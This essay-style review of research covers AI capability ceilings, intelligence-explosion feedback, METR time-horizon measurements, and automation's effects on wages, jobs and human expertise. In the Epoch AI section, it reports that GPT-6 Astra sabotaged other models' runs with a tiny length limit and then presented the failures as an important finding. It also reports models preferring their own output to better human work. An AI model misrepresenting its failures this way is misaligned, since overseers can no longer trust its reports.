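For AI software, supply and need look much more closely matched. Tadepalli asks whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of computers and human researchers. Better software lets the same computers do the work of more AI researchers, but each further improvement takes more research than the last. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI's efficiency more than doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Tadepalli's central estimate is a factor of 2.1, which is barely enough, with a 95% interval from about 1.4 to 5.7.

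AI must also take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, and Tadepalli's central estimate easily meets this second condition. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, which drew each uncertain number from a plausible range. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too poor. The most useful measurement would be how quickly AI gets cheaper to run at a given level of performance, since knowing that alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

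### Testing work that people can't do

Developers also need to know whether a new system is better than the old one. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. Tadepalli uses it to estimate how quickly AI takes over research tasks.

The measure becomes less reliable as models improve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could already do nearly everything in the test, which contained few very long tasks. Making more of them requires a lot of human work. If three experts each attempted a hundred month-long tasks, they would need 25 years of work in total.

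Equal multiples of task length also do not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. The pace of progress can therefore change even while task length doubles at a steady rate.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful.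 In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

People could still recognise these failures, so developers can try to train models to do better. Training becomes harder when a model's judgement is about as good as that of the people who grade it. Developers can then no longer tell an improvement from a plausible mistake, unless they have an external check such as a proof checker or can wait to see how things turn out. This could hold AI near human level in subjects such as philosophy or long-term strategy, even while it continued to improve at mathematics.

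### Is the feedback strong enough?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. He argues that developers need exponentially more resources to maintain the present pace and that returns diminish sharply. As of September, he saw no sign of runaway acceleration.

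Naam also thinks popular forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate how much research AI can do alone, because real research is messier than a benchmark task.

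The best evidence against Naam's view came out in November. METR spent eleven weeks on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. The report estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

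In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. That may be why the acceleration was hard to see in September.

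METR's findings seriously weaken Naam's argument that progress isn't accelerating. They don't refute his claim that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, because a company can double its pace once and then stay at the new speed. A test of self-sustaining improvement would also have to hold computing power fixed, which Anthropic didn't do. Tadepalli estimates that the feedback is close to the threshold for sustaining itself, while Naam estimates that it is far below. They use different models, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap that large suggests nobody knows well how strong the feedback is.

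### Stopping below the limits of intelligence

If an intelligence explosion began, it could still end long before AI reached the highest possible intelligence. Ord expects growth to speed up as AI replaces human researchers, then continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off. He lists several reasons it might level off early. Even the best possible neural network may use computing power much less efficiently than some design nobody has thought of. Some skills may be impossible to train because the necessary data don't exist, as with knowledge that people never put into words. The system may also become too large or complicated to improve further.

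A standard equation for growth that levels off is

growth rate = k × (1 − A/K),

where A is the system's present capability, K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate far below it. When A is a tenth of K, growth is still at 90% of its full speed. Measurements at that stage would give little warning of a ceiling only ten times higher, and they couldn't distinguish it from one a million times higher. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect obstacles to bend rapid growth into an S-shaped curve eventually, but consider the point at which this happens unknown.

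Ord also warns that unlimited growth in one measure need not mean unlimited intelligence. An infinite time horizon would mean only that a system could do the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability. Similarly, a system with unlimited computing power might still fail at tasks whose answers developers cannot reliably score.

Even without an intelligence explosion, AI could surpass what people can do together. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the debate about explosions is the right one to have. In his introduction to Naam's essay, he had already argued that AI is improving so quickly that it will probably become strongly superhuman in most respects even without an explosion. Steady progress can eventually pass any fixed human standard if it doesn't level off first.

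## What a ceiling would mean for wages and employment

An employer hires a person for a particular set of tasks, and AI could replace that person by doing those tasks well enough at a lower cost. AI that never exceeded humanity's collective capacity could still replace most individuals, because that capacity includes everything any individual can do.

Suppose an insurer pays 500 people $40 an hour to assess claims, and AI can do an hour's worth of their work equally well for $5, including the cost of checking it. The insurer would save money by replacing all 500, even though the AI does nothing that they couldn't do.

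A ceiling therefore protects employment only if it keeps AI from doing some valuable tasks. A ceiling exactly at humanity's collective capacity would still let AI do every task people can do. A much lower ceiling would protect many jobs, and so would a practical ceiling that kept AI expensive. If AI needed $60 of computing power to process the claims an employee handles in an hour, the insurer would keep its staff because they cost less, even though AI could do the work.

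### A model of wages and automation

Wages depend on how scarce labour is. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains that before the Industrial Revolution land was scarce and an extra worker added little output, so most people earned barely enough to live on. Technology and machines then improved much faster than the workforce grew. Labour became the scarce input, and average pay rose to about twenty times subsistence level. Korinek sees no reason for labour to stay scarce once machines can do everything workers do.

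In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model this change. They divide all work into very small tasks and order them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs for each. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises over time. As in Tadepalli's model of AI research, the tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

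Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital (here, machines) and L the amount of labour. One unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one unit of labour. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output Y and the wage w are

Y = 1 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²/L)

w = (Y × (1 − a) / L)²

as long as *a* is below K/(K + L). Beyond that point output stays at K + L and the wage stays at 1. With three units of capital and one of labour, the point comes at 75%:

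| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.71 | 1.65 | 96% |
| 50% | 3 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 60% | 3.57 | 2.04 | 57% |
| 75% | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 100% | 4 | 1 | 25% |

Wages rise at first because machines free people to concentrate on the remaining tasks. When half of the tasks are automated, three units of capital cover that half and one unit of labour covers the rest, so the automated tasks get three times as much input as the others. Labour still limits output, and employers pay well for it.

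As automation continues, machines are spread over more tasks and workers crowd into those that remain. When 75% of tasks are automated, every task gets the same amount of input, so an extra worker adds exactly as much output as an extra machine. By then the wage has fallen by more than half from its peak, although output has grown by a third and a quarter of all tasks still need a person. With this much capital, a ceiling that stopped AI at 80% of tasks would have no effect on wages.

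### A bound on human tasks is not a bound on AI

In the long run, wages depend on how many very complex tasks people can do. If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, and the distribution of tasks by complexity has a thick tail, each increase in the complexity machines can handle automates only a modest share of the remaining tasks. People then always have enough work, and wages can rise forever. If the tail is too thin, machines take over the remaining tasks faster than capital accumulates, and wages eventually collapse.

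If there is a limit to how complex human work can be, machines eventually reach it. Wages then collapse, no matter how much people save and invest. Korinek and Suh take this possibility seriously because the brain's computing power is finite.

The maximum in this argument is on the difficulty of human tasks, not on AI's ability. If the distribution of task difficulty has a thick tail, AI keeps improving without limit and wages keep rising too. If there is a maximum, AI could stop improving once it mastered the hardest paid task, and wages would still collapse. To work out what a ceiling on AI would mean for wages, we would therefore need to know both where it was and which human tasks were above it.

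Deutsch thinks that people and machines can both understand anything. His view might suggest that there is no limit to the tasks people can do, but it doesn't imply that there are any tasks only people can do.

A ceiling that did leave tasks for people could be very good for them. Suppose AI stopped permanently at 90% of tasks while investors kept adding machines. Labour would become scarcer relative to machines, and the wage in the example above would rise towards 1/(1 − a)², which is 100. Investors would stop before the wage got that high, because each additional machine earns less. If they stopped when a machine returned 14% a year, the break-even point in Korinek and Suh's simulations, the wage would settle at about 44. With only three units of capital, however, the wage under the same ceiling would be 1.

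### The race between automation and investment

The amount of capital matters this much because more machines make the remaining human tasks scarcer. Increasing capital from three units to nine raises the wage at 75% automation from 1 to 4, and the wage doesn't fall to 1 until machines can do 90% of tasks.

Automation also encourages people to invest. In the original example, a unit of capital earns 0.02 at 25% automation, 0.25 at 50% and 1 at 75%. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. For the unbounded case, Korinek and Suh derive exact conditions, which with the values in their simulations are:

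- If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 9% a year, wages eventually grow at twice that rate.
- Between 9% and 18% a year, wages still grow, but faster automation makes them grow more slowly. At 15%, for example, they grow by 6% a year.
- Above 18% a year, wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there.

They also simulate four scenarios. Each starts with machines doing 61% of tasks and workers receiving about two-thirds of all income.

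| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks a year, without end | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
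| Bout of automation | Many tasks very quickly, with a long tail left over | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the two AGI scenarios, wages collapse even though output eventually grows by 18% a year. The bout-of-automation scenario is the most relevant to a ceiling, because AI in that scenario never reaches the most complex tasks. Workers do well in the end, but they have to wait nine years for capital to catch up before they earn a decent wage.

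The scenarios illustrate how the model works and aren't forecasts. Nobody has measured how complex human tasks are in this sense, so we don't know which tail is realistic. The basic model also assumes that all workers are identical and that any machine can do any automated task. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in the most complex task they can do, a shrinking minority may earn more and more while everyone else earns the same as a machine.

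Two of Korinek and Suh's other extensions have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as certain minerals, wages eventually collapse even under business as usual, after peaking at about ten years in their simulation. But if machines also speed up research, an hour of work produces more and more, and wages can grow very fast even when a worker is worth no more than a machine. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely to matter, and I don't expect either to operate alone.

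### Comparative advantage and cheap computing

Economists often answer fears about automation with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, under which two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 20 reports or 10 letters, while a person can write one report or four letters. In the time it takes to write one letter, the AI could write two reports, but the person could write only a quarter of one. It therefore makes sense for the person to write the letters and the AI to write the reports.

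This works while AI time is scarce, but it may guarantee only a very low wage. In the same example, the AI could write the four letters the person writes in an hour in 24 minutes, so nobody will pay more for an hour of the person's time than for 24 minutes of the AI's. The person can earn up to $40 an hour if the AI costs $100 an hour, but only up to 40 cents if it costs $1.

If all other prices also fell a hundredfold, 40 cents might buy as much as $40 did before. But housing and food need land and energy, and data centres compete for both. Comparative advantage ensures that people are worth hiring at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on.

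In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss a common version of the argument, in which people are to AGI as ants are to people. A superintelligence might still find it worthwhile to trade with people, because it would have better things to do than their work. Benzell and Fradkin suggest that a paper by Pascual Restrepo can be read as a formal treatment of this idea.

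In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or advancing science, from "supplementary" work, which might include crafts, hospitality and design. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, but it can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work.

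In this model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, or shares it with people. If people alone did some of this work, its supply would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and its price would rise until it was worth using computing power to do it. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, but only because it pays too little to justify automating it.

No one can then earn more than the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Wages stay above zero but stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income approaches zero. If the world had a hundred times the computing power needed to replace all human work, workers would receive at most about 1% of income.

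Restrepo also proves that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If they were, some workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to, and earn more. The proof holds only if labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. Otherwise, workers in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for land and materials.

In *Discussion*, a published reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain from here on, because Restrepo's proof starts from an economy with no computing power and today's economy is already partly automated. The starting point matters in the worked example from Korinek and Suh's model, where the wage is 1 with no automation and 1 with full automation. Workers end up no worse off than they were at the start, but someone who earns 2.25 at the halfway point loses more than half of that by full automation.

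In Restrepo's model, a shortage of computing power would also make the change easier to live through, because firms would automate each task gradually and total wages would rise throughout. If AI's abilities are the constraint instead, a new ability can suddenly eliminate demand for a skill, and wages jump up or down. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, with computing costs delaying some kinds of automation for a long time. They cite an analysis of computer vision that found people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

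### Jobs that people keep for people

People may also choose not to automate some work. Korinek and Suh call positions such as priest, judge and lawmaker "nostalgic jobs" if people reserve them for humans even after machines could do them equally well. Enough of these jobs would have the same effect on wages as a ceiling on AI.

The share of tasks that people must keep for wages to stay above a machine's earnings depends on how much capital there is. In the basic model, it must be larger than L/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labour. With three units of capital for each unit of labour, people would have to keep more than a quarter of all tasks. With 99 units, just over 1% would be enough, and keeping 10% would give a wage of about 30. These figures assume that nothing can easily replace the human tasks. People with only a mild preference for a human waiter will switch to a machine when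 the price difference gets large enough.

Restrepo thinks such preferences may weaken. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI system knew them perfectly, never tired and was as good as the world's best therapists. Korinek and Suh similarly suggest that if AI systems turned out to be much fairer than human judges, leaving verdicts to people might become hard to defend.

Sport is a harder case for Restrepo. Thompson and colleagues point out that people watch athletes for their struggle and achievement, so a machine that ran faster would not be doing the same job. Chess seems to support this, since people still follow human champions who would lose to a chess program on a phone. But few people earn a living from chess, and millions of displaced office workers couldn't all find an audience.

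A government could also slow automation deliberately. Korinek and Suh simulate one that wants wages to grow as fast as possible in their baseline AGI scenario. It doesn't interfere until year 14, then holds automation back, and wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had. Automating and sharing the proceeds might sacrifice less. Restrepo mentions a universal income and public ownership of computing power as ways to do that, which would give people money but not necessarily jobs.

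### Employment and pay so far

American employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). So AI hasn't replaced most workers, but economists disagree about whether it has harmed some groups, especially young people starting office careers.

The most detailed evidence that language models have affected employment comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of American firms, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks language models could affect. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by 11% in the two most exposed groups since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and had grown by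 10% in the other three.

The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than they would have had if they had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% fewer in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay had hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use it more to assist their own work.

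Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that these patterns don't prove AI is the cause. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and allowing for this shrinks the estimated gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 18 percentage points to 9. This may overcorrect, since AI could be affecting graduates because it is good at what colleges teach. More worryingly, between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in a large national survey.

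Timing is another difficulty, because Iscenko and Millet, whose work is described in a Brookings review, found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT. They blame rising interest rates. This explanation looks weaker now, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues get almost the same result when they allow for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

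The main contrary evidence is about unemployment. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the official monthly household survey for June to August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change the result.

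Both findings could be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a less exposed occupation, which lowers employment in programming without raising unemployment. The affected group is also small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed groups. Even if AI caused the entire 19% gap, the gap would equal only about 1% of all jobs in the sample.

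This helps explain why broader studies find so little effect. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an analysis by Yale's Budget Lab, dated 14 October, found no clear link between AI use and employment. Official data on particular occupations show slightly more evidence of a link. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) describes 18 occupations exposed to AI, with about 10 million jobs, where employment fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025 while total employment grew by 0.8%. If the 18 had kept pace with total employment, they would have had about 100,000 more jobs.

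The evidence on pay conflicts more directly. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a report from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found that real wage growth fell 6.7% in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no effect on employment, which is nearly the reverse of the payroll results. The decline was 24.3% for service workers, but there was no significant effect on top earners.

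A decline of that size in about two years seems too large for AI to have caused alone. Something else may have affected low-paid exposed occupations at the same time. The payroll data also measure only base pay, which excludes bonuses, overtime and shares, so employers could have cut total pay without the cuts appearing in the data.

Slower hiring is also harder to see than layoffs, because nobody can point to the person who didn't get the job. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be affecting the labour market through slower hiring. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) expects AI to change the tasks within jobs more than the number of jobs, over years and probably decades. He expects the disruption to stay uneven, with sudden changes in particular occupations but no lasting mass unemployment.

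The labor market's stability so far is only weak evidence for that forecast. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise early in automation and fall late, so rising or steady wages don't show that AI will stop before the fall begins. The hiring figures come from a period when AI could not do most jobs from start to finish. If AI caused even part of the decline in young people's employment, it did so long before it could match what people can do collectively.

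## Which human expertise would last

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages depend on how many tasks only people can do. Someone choosing a career also needs to know which tasks those will be, and that depends on what stops AI from taking them over. The skills protected by a shortage of training data would differ from those protected by a law or a customer's preference.

| What people would still do | Why AI might not take over | What would erode this |
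|---|---|---|
| Use knowledge that nobody has written down | Models can't extract facts that are missing from their data | Sensors and logs that record experts at work |
| Judge work that has no external check | Only human graders can tell the model which answers are better | Large records of past decisions and how they turned out |
| Take responsibility for decisions | Laws and customers want a person to hold to account | Insurers or AI companies that accept liability |
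| Choose goals | People want their own wishes to count | People who stop paying attention and accept what AI suggests |
| Check AI output | AI makes mistakes that people can catch | Fewer mistakes, better automatic checks, and people losing the skill |

Unwritten knowledge is probably less safe from automation than it looks. An engineer may be able to hear that a pump will soon fail. A model can't learn this from text if nobody has described the sound, but it might be able to learn it from microphone recordings and a few years of repair logs. Experts often supply the missing data themselves. An expert who corrects an AI system earns a wage today, but the corrections train the system to manage without the expert, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) calls the "codifier's curse". Refusing to correct the system doesn't help the expert much if a competitor will sell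 the same corrections.

Responsibility and the choice of goals could stay with people even if AI had no ceiling, but neither would necessarily provide many jobs. One engineer can take responsibility for fifty designs in the time it used to take to draw one, unless the law requires a thorough check of each. Even if AI could predict exactly how a new road would affect a town, the residents would still have to choose between quiet streets and shorter journeys. That choice is closer to a right than to a skill, and because every resident can make it, nobody will earn much from it.

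### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess players were among the first experts to work with a machine that was better than they were. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but for years afterwards a person with a chess program could beat a program alone. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had chess programs, and Hydra, one of the strongest chess machines of the time, was eliminated early. The amateurs were good at knowing which program to trust in which kind of position, and when to have it search further ahead.

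This advantage shrank as engines improved, even though the human partners got no worse. Suppose an engine makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 moves. Its human partner corrects 30 of them but also replaces 10 good moves with bad ones, so the team makes 30 mistakes. A later engine makes only 10 mistakes. The partner corrects the same share, 6 of the 10, but still replaces 10 good moves with bad ones, so the team makes 14 mistakes, four more than the engine alone. In correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days over each move, nearly every game between leading players now ends in a draw, so a person can add very little.

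Professional chess survived because it sells contests between people. Organisers ban engines during play. The website Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022. But players now prepare differently, because everyone can look up the moves that engines rate highest. A player's team searches for sound moves that the next opponent won't have studied. Grandmasters also used to analyse unfinished games overnight before play resumed, but that work disappeared in the 1990s, when organisers stopped adjourning games because engines had made the practice pointless.

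All of this depended on customers wanting to watch people, not on a limit to how good engines could get. That offers accountants little reassurance, because their clients just want a correct tax return.

### Radiologists

Radiology is a better guide to most professions, because patients want a correct diagnosis and care less about how the hospital reaches it. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, since AI would outperform them within five years or perhaps ten. Narayanan points out that employment in radiology has grown instead, and that radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015.

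One reason is that radiologists spend only about 36% of their time reading images, according to a study of three hospitals that Mousa cites. If AI made reading three times as fast, each scan would take 24% less of a radiologist's time. Hospitals would then need to do about a third more scans to keep every radiologist busy. That is quite plausible, since doctors order more scans when scans get quicker and cheaper. Most health systems also still want a doctor to take responsibility for the diagnosis.

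The work of reading scans is less secure. In Sweden, two radiologists normally examine each screening mammogram. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to this system or to one in which AI marked suspicious areas and sent only the riskiest images to two readers. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced the reading work by 44%. Hinton was wrong about radiologists' employment, but their pay isn't evidence of whether there is a limit to how well AI can read scans.

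### Checking as the scarce input

Catalini and colleagues expect work such as a radiologist's sign-off on an AI system's reading to become scarce. For every task, they compare the cost of automating it with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verification falls slowly if at all because it is mostly an expert's time.

Suppose a consultant charges $1,000 for a report that AI can write for $1, and an expert who earns $100 an hour needs three hours to check it. The checked report costs $301. Making the AI a hundred times cheaper would save another 99 cents, while halving the checking time would save $150.

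In simplified form, Catalini and colleagues write the cost of verification as

c = w × t / S,

where w is the expert's wage, S is the expert's experience, and t is how long it takes to find out whether the work was any good. More experience makes checking more efficient, but they assume that wages rise faster than experience does. If four times the experience brings eight times the wage, the better expert's check costs twice as much. Checking is most expensive for work such as corporate strategy, where the results take years to appear.

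Expensive checking doesn't guarantee work for checkers, because firms can skip it. Suppose one report in 50 contains a mistake that costs the client $20,000. A $300 check that catches every such mistake prevents $400 of expected losses, so it is worth doing. But a firm that pays for only a tenth of the damage saves only $40 by checking, and will prefer to take the risk. Catalini and colleagues expect unchecked AI work to spread wherever liability is weak, so they favour strict liability and compulsory insurance. The demand for human checkers may therefore depend on liability law as much as on what AI can do.

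The argument is weakest where programs can do the checking. Catalini and colleagues accept this and give mathematical proofs and protein folding as examples. The Lean community could certify the Riemann proof without anyone reading all of it.

AI could check AI's work on everything else, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this produces false confidence, because the checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. Suppose an AI system gets 10% of tasks wrong. A checker that misses a tenth of these errors leaves 1% of tasks wrong, but one that misses four-fifths of them leaves 8% wrong, and a firm that thought it had the better checker wouldn't notice the difference. The experiments in which copies of one model mostly agreed with each other make this a reasonable worry.

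However, an AI checker can replace a person if it leaves fewer errors than the person would for the same money, even if it isn't independent. Firms can also use models from different developers, or ask an AI system to put its work into a form that a program can check.

Human checkers, like the chess player's partner, help only if they fix more mistakes than they introduce. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Teams gained when the people were better at the task than the AI, and lost when the AI was better. Margondai, Rader and colleagues caution in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that the results varied enormously and that most of the experiments used simple systems from before modern language models.

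### Losing and gaining the skill to check

People also have to be able to do the checking. A senior lawyer can spot a bad clause because they spent years drafting contracts as a junior. If AI drafts all the contracts, firms save money now but in twenty years may find nobody qualified to check them. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". Each firm has an incentive to let its competitors train the juniors.

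Experienced professionals may lose skills too, though the evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study that tested this directly. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

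The study wasn't randomised, and Margondai and colleagues collect several objections to it. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection. Neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. An earlier randomised trial had also found that this type of AI didn't improve detection, which makes it less clear why doctors would come to depend on it.

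The evidence from aviation is older and more convincing. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying had held up well despite years of automation. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and working out what had failed, which are the skills a checker needs most.

People who are still learning may be at greater risk. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67%. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write the code.

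Other professionals have gained skill from AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-service agents whose software suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and those who had used the suggestions stayed faster when outages made them unavailable. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 and found that the quality of play changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo. Margondai and colleagues also cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' mathematics.

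Go players study with AI but have to play without it, and the customer-service agents read each suggestion before deciding what to send. The programmers who delegated the coding got much less practice. I suspect the amount of practice matters more than the profession or the type of AI, though nobody has tested this across all of these settings. If I'm right, firms could keep the people who check AI's work skilled by having them do some of the work unaided, though this would reduce output somewhat.

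### Epoch AI's test on its own work

How much checking AI needs depends on how good its work is. Epoch AI tests the quality of that work on jobs its own staff do. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score was the share of the requirements for a human employee that the work met, so 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to AI.

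The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a colleague had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

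*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November tests of newer models, in which none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is another reason to be careful about letting AI check AI.

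Most of these are failures of judgement in work without an external check, so human expertise in that kind of work seems to be lasting for now. But Epoch AI had already removed a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably. If Epoch AI removes every task that models learn to do, models will always fail the remaining tasks. The leading score also rose by 17 points in less than a month, if the two rounds are comparable.

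Freelance work shows a similar trend from a lower starting point. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that when the test came out, the best AI system did work at least as good as a paid professional's on 2.5% of projects, while Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%.

### Narayanan's account of changing roles

In his July 2026 keynote at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Narayanan argued that people will move from doing work to directing and evaluating it. He divides software engineering into three layers: deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product the engineers can answer for. AI shortens only the coding, which he estimates is about a third of the work. Even if coding became instant, the total work would fall by only about a third, and demand for software would have to rise 50% to keep every engineer employed.

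Narayanan compares AI's effect on work to putting engines in rowing boats. In his account, the engines took over the physical work, but the human jobs became more specialised rather than disappearing. A modern ship may have dozens of roles concerned with where to go and how to get there. *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026) quotes an interview in which he expects AI to do any task that someone can specify precisely, and people to keep the work between those tasks, such as figuring out what to do next.

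Narayanan's evidence on reliability helps explain why evaluation takes so much work. If an agent that is right 70% of the time always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a firm can hand those tasks over. If it instead has a 30% chance of failing at any task, someone has to check everything. Over about two years of model releases, his team found that accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

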